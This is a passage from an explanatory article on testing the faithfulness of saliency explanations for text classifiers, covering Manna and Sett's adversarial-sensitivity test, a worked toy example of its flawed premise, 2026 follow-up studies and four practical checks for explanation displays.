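| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
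| Gradient times input | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.56 |

LIME and SHAP did well on both masking and attack tests. Gradient times input did badly on masking tests but well on attack tests, while the plain gradient had the lowest adversarial sensitivity. Manna and Sett recommend adversarial sensitivity as a basic test and argue that masking tests are inconsistent with it.

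### Does a new label mean new reasoning?

In this example, a model adds up one fixed number per word and predicts Positive if the total is above zero. An attack replaces "brilliant" with "bright" in "a brilliant but long and slow film". The numbers are invented, and words not shown have a value of zero.

| Text and label explained | brilliant / bright | long | slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
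| Original, for Positive | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Edited, for Positive | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Edited, for Negative | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

With the usual conversion from totals to probabilities, the model is 73% confident in each label, so the example would pass Manna and Sett's 70% threshold. The model adds up the words in the same way both times, and the table explains this completely and accurately. If both maps explain Positive, the words keep the same order and the distance is 0, so a completely accurate explanation fails the test. If each map explains the label the model predicted, the order reverses and the distance is 1.

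The premise is therefore not generally true, and a method can score well on the test merely by keeping track of signs. This may explain much of the results table. High scores such as LIME's 0.86 are well above 0.5, so the rankings had partly reversed. Changing a name or a number affects the text very little, yet it produced the largest distances for LIME, SHAP and both "times input" methods on SST. AG News has four labels, so evidence against one isn't automatically evidence for another, and the distances for these methods were smaller. If the plain gradient discards signs, as a norm does, its rankings would not show the reversal and it would get a low score.

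Manna and Sett don't say which label each map explained, so this account is unconfirmed. Repeating the test with maps that explain the same label before and after the attack would check it. The attack on names and numbers appears to have succeeded on fewer than 1% of SST sentences, so those distances come from few examples.

Random scores would average about 0.5, which is better than the plain gradient and close to integrated gradients. The comparison could still be circular, because the word attack starts with the words whose deletion matters most, and LIME and SHAP also estimate importance by removing words.

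On the present evidence, masking words is a more useful test than adversarial examples for comparing explanations of one model, provided that the tester includes random masking and removes few words. Adversarial examples are still useful for testing because they are much closer to ordinary text than masked text is. Testers who use them should check whether the saliency map predicts the effect of particular edits, not merely whether the map changes.

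### Tests from 2026

No later study appears to have repeated Manna and Sett's test with a fixed label, but several newer proposals check a map against the effect of edits. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) counts how often changing the top-ranked input moves the prediction more than an equal change to the bottom-ranked one. This is a modest requirement, though it isn't obvious what an equal change would be for words.

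*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if its scores predict the effects of edits within a stated margin, and adds the condition that the model's training covered texts edited in that way. This added condition answers the objection that masked texts are unfamiliar to the model, much as Hase and colleagues' training on shortened texts does. But most existing classifiers would need retraining to meet it, and the explanation would then describe the retrained model rather than the original.

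For large language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes holding the amount of retained input constant when comparing explanations, so that none looks better only because its test removed more text. It compares explanations for Llama and Mistral models at retention levels from 5% to 95%, averaging over 15 random alterations at each level. It doesn't test whether the explanations can identify the words that an attack changed.

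### Four checks for any display

A reader who can run the model can test a display without deciding which definition of faithfulness is best. For the test, they need the original text, the edited text and the edit record.

1. Run the model after every edit and note its confidence in one fixed label. A gradient score only estimates an edit's effect, and a display that gives only the final label can hide an edit that did nothing. For the film review, this means recording the probability of Positive with "anyone" and again with "inadequate".

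2. Starting from the final text each time, undo one edit and run the model again. If the original label returns, the attack depended on that edit. If no single reversal restores the label, try pairs, because two edits may each be enough. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) applies a similar idea to a dementia classifier by masking the highest-ranked words and then restoring them to see whether the prediction recovers.

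3. Make the same number of random edits under the same rules, and repeat this many times. If one random replacement in three also turns the review Negative, the model was close to changing its label anyway, and "inadequate" tells us little about it.

4. Compute a second importance measure that works differently, for the same label. If the attack or the first map used gradients, leave-one-out importance is a better choice than another gradient formula. When the two disagree about a word, replace it with several ordinary alternatives and see which measure better predicts the change in confidence.
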